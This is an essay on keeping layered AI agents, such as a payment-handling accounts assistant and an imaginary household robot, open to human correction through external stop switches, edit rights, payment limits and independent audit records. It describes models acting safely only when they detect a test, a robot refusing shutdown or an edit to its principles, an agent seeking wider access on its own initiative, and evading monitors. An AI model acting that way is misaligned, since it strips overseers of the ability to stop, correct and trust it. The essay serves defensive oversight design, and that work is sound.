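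Shapiro and colleagues value communication in plain language because people can read it, but a readable message can still be false or leave out what matters. In ACE, Task Prosecution judges whether its own tasks have succeeded, and the layers pass up only what seems significant. The layer that most needs checking therefore helps select the evidence used to check it. Monitoring during tests may not be enough either. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) reports that some current models already behave safely when they recognise a simulation and behave differently once they detect real use.

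A higher layer may see a problem but act too slowly to prevent the harm. If it corrects a payment by sending a new instruction down through several models, the bank may execute the original order first. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares this problem to braking a train. No regulation can shorten a train's stopping distance, but a speed limit can make that distance safe. Similarly, a delay before an agent's large payments gives the higher layer more time to correct them.

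The argument also assumes, without stating it, that the higher layer would make the corrections that people would want. Without that assumption, the argument shows at most that one part of the agent can control another.

### When the corrector is another model

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) orders authority differently from ACE, with human users first, followed by the organisation that runs the agent, the main model, its sub-agents and finally the tools. It doesn't treat the main model as inherently trustworthy. It argues that a person should be able to delegate a limited task, see what the agent did with that authority, intervene while it is working, and contest the result.

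In ACE, by contrast, the Aspirational Layer receives input only from other layers, so an owner's objection reaches it only if the layers below detect the objection and pass it on.

For example, Jeeves, the imaginary household robot, has a mission to serve its owners obediently, but that mission ranks below universal principles such as reducing suffering. If an instruction conflicts with those principles, Jeeves politely declines and explains why.

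An agent can refuse an instruction and still be corrigible. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to the people with legitimate authority over it, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, however malicious. If an owner told Jeeves to injure a visitor, Jeeves should refuse.

But suppose Jeeves has turned off the heating because of the false boiler report, and the owner orders it to shut down so that someone can rewrite its principles. Jeeves may conclude that obeying would increase suffering and refuse that order too. The same rule produces both refusals, and the example makes no exception for orders to stop or change.

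A designer could allow Jeeves to decline a task but never to resist a stop or an edit. This distinction shouldn't depend on how Jeeves interprets an order, so the owner needs a physical switch and a way to replace the constitution without the Aspirational Layer's approval. The designer also needs to define a safe way to stop, since a robot carrying a pan of boiling water shouldn't go limp. Soares and colleagues raise the same problem for an agent controlling heavy machinery on a building site.

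### What people need in order to correct an agent

The rights to stop and edit an agent have to be held outside every layer, and no layer can be allowed to write to the mechanisms that enforce them. The overseer also needs reports that don't depend on the layer under review. *The Law of Stop* similarly concludes that where nobody can assure a stop from inside an agent, safety has to come from permissions, gates and external controls that don't need the agent's cooperation.

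A stop has to cover everything that can act, including helper programs, sub-agents and scheduled jobs. Revoking credentials is usually more dependable than hunting for each running process, because it also removes access from processes the staff have overlooked. Protecting edit rights has to include protecting the permissions themselves, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave with O'Hara.

The agent should also stop if one of its controls breaks. Jing ran 32 tests with deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file or an unwritable log. The system failed closed (refused to proceed) in 87.5% of them. The other cases matter because an agent that continues without its log leaves its overseers with an incomplete record.

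The accounts assistant meets these conditions only in part.

| What staff need to do | What the design already provides | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop payments | One gateway, made of ordinary software, through which every order passes | A switch that only staff can use, and no automatic restart after a stop |
| Act before the money leaves | Nothing, if the gateway sends orders immediately | A waiting period, such as one payment run a day |
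| Change the rules | Staff-only control of the supplier file, the list of disputes and the sandbox configuration | The same control over the models' prompts, the payment software and any standing endorsements |
| See what the assistant did | The gateway's log and the bank's statement | A regular comparison of the statement with the ledger |
| See what it failed to do | The gateway's record of incoming mail | A comparison of that mail with invoice records and payments |

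If a clerk asks the planning layer which bills it has paid, that layer is reporting on its own actions. The bank's statement is better evidence because no part of the assistant produces it. Staff can also use the statement to check the gateway, whose own log would be unreliable if an attacker had taken over the gateway. In that case, staff would have to block payments at the bank, so they need a bank login that the assistant does not hold.

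Omissions are harder to detect than wrong payments. If the planner leaves a genuine bill unpaid, the bank statement shows nothing unusual. Staff would find the omission by comparing the bills due with the payments made, or the supplier would eventually complain.

These arrangements let people correct the assistant, but people can still use them badly. Jing points out that an agent may ask for wider access and persuade someone to grant it. In one unattended test, the agent requested wider access on its own initiative, and the request failed because there was no approval channel.

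### Layers that fail together

A company may build several layers on the same model, and a flaw in that model can affect all of them. Suppose that a planning model goes wrong in 1% of tasks and a reviewing model in 5%. If the failures were independent, both would go wrong in 0.05% of tasks, or 5 in 10,000. In general, though, for failure rates a and b,

P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

and the actual figure can be as high as that limit. If every task that defeats the planner also defeats the reviewer, both fail in 1% of tasks, or 100 in 10,000, and the reviewer catches nothing.

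Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, discuss shared failures in a different arrangement. One of their checks covers the user's intent, another covers whether conditions are suitable for acting, and a third covers the physical execution. Each check deals with a different danger, so all of them must succeed. If they do so with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then

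P(safe) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2

If the three checks succeed with probabilities of 99%, 98% and 97%, the system is safe at least 94% of the time. Making the first check perfect raises this only to 95%, because the other two can still fail. The formula doesn't assume that the checks fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same tasks, fewer tasks go wrong overall, and the formula underestimates safety. But the planner and its reviewer are meant to catch each other's mistakes, so shared failures make the system less safe than a calculation assuming independence would suggest.

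Bensalem and colleagues suggest using different language models in different layers. They expect this to help only partly, because the models share much of their training data and examine the same plan. In Jing's test of prompts, for example, models from three companies each refused few or none of the disguised attacks.

Ordinary software gives a more independent check because a flaw in the planning model doesn't change how the payment layer compares an account number with the supplier file. Software checks can still fail together if they rely on the same record. For example, an error in the supplier file would defeat every check that uses it.

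### Wrong aims at the top

A hierarchy can also spread a mistake. If its top layer has the wrong aims, the layers below will pursue them, perhaps competently. ACE makes this worse because its top layer can modify any other layer, including one that might have blocked a harmful plan. Using several models at the top, as Shapiro and colleagues recommend, doesn't help if they all share the same fault.

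A better remedy is to separate authority over plans from control over tools and rules. The planning layer directs the accounts assistant's work but can't rewrite the payment layer, which therefore still blocks a plan to pay disputed invoices. But the planning layer also can't repair the payment layer when it malfunctions. If a rule starts wrongly blocking every payment on a Friday evening, suppliers may have to wait until someone returns on Monday.

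The company might want to give the planner emergency powers for such cases. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) notes that emergency powers in human government, from Roman dictators to modern constitutions, have tended to expand and become normal when the conditions that stabilise them weaken. The planner's emergency powers should therefore expire automatically, and the planner should not be able to renew them.

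### Limits on rights and what a model is trying to do

Separation doesn't change a model's aims. Soares and colleagues compare restraining a badly designed system to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread. They consider it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a smarter system may find a way around limits that seemed secure. Penalties have the same weakness, since a system penalized under one definition of deception has a reason to look for a kind that the definition misses.

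*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that if an agent accepts correction only because it can't avoid it, the arrangement lasts only until the agent is capable enough to escape. An agent might instead come to endorse correction through its own reasoning, for instance because this maintains people's trust. But whether that differs from having the right aims is an open question.

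The objection is sound as far as motives are concerned, and separation shouldn't be presented as a way to make a model corrigible. Limits are still worth having because they can bound the damage and give people time to respond. If the gateway sends at most £L a day, and staff detect wrong payments and stop them within d days, then

loss ≤ L × d

If the daily limit is £20,000 and staff check the bank statement every working day, the company can lose at most £20,000 before they act. If they check weekly, it can lose £100,000 over five working days. This bound holds however the planner behaves, as long as the planner can't change the limit or find another way to pay. It doesn't cover harm that can't be measured in money or undone with it, such as the disclosure of a secret.

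The extra time also has to lead to action. Under a proposal by Vincent Conitzer, a dangerous AI system would shut itself down. *The Law of Stop* criticises the proposal for assuming that the system's developers would then stop building stronger ones. Similarly, a company that sees its planner repeatedly request payment of disputed invoices should find out why and perhaps replace the model. If the company just lets the gateway keep refusing, it is relying on the planner never finding a gap. A more capable replacement may find gaps that the old model missed, so staff should review the whole separation whenever they change models.

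### What has been tested

ACE's contribution to corrigibility is only an argument. The shutdown results are mathematical but concern idealised agents. Bensalem and colleagues present a position paper, and nobody yet knows how to estimate its probabilities well for real agents.

There is better evidence that outside controls can restrain an agent. Jing ran the same commands with and without the sandbox. In 45 of the 88 valid comparisons, the command was refused with the sandbox and executed without it, and the reverse never happened. This measures containment, but not whether people notice a problem and correct it. In a review of 89 sources, Surapani and colleagues found that few documented deployments reliably make each important action traceable to a person, keep it within what that person delegated, and let someone contest it afterwards.

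*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) argues that earlier work on corrigibility offers no way to measure whether a particular agent accepts correction. It introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark for stop messages placed in web pages, tool results or other text that a malicious agent reads. These messages use the same channel as prompt injection, so they could be useful against an agent that belongs to someone else. They are a poor way for operators to stop their own agents, because they work only if the model reads and obeys them, and a planner shielded from outside text would never receive them.

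A company could test its own assistant more directly by connecting it to a simulated bank. Staff would press the stop switch halfway through a payment run and count the orders that still went out. They would change a rule and check whether the next run followed it. They would also make one layer report false results to see whether the overseer noticed. Repeating these tests on a single-layer assistant with the same model and tools would show how much separation helped.
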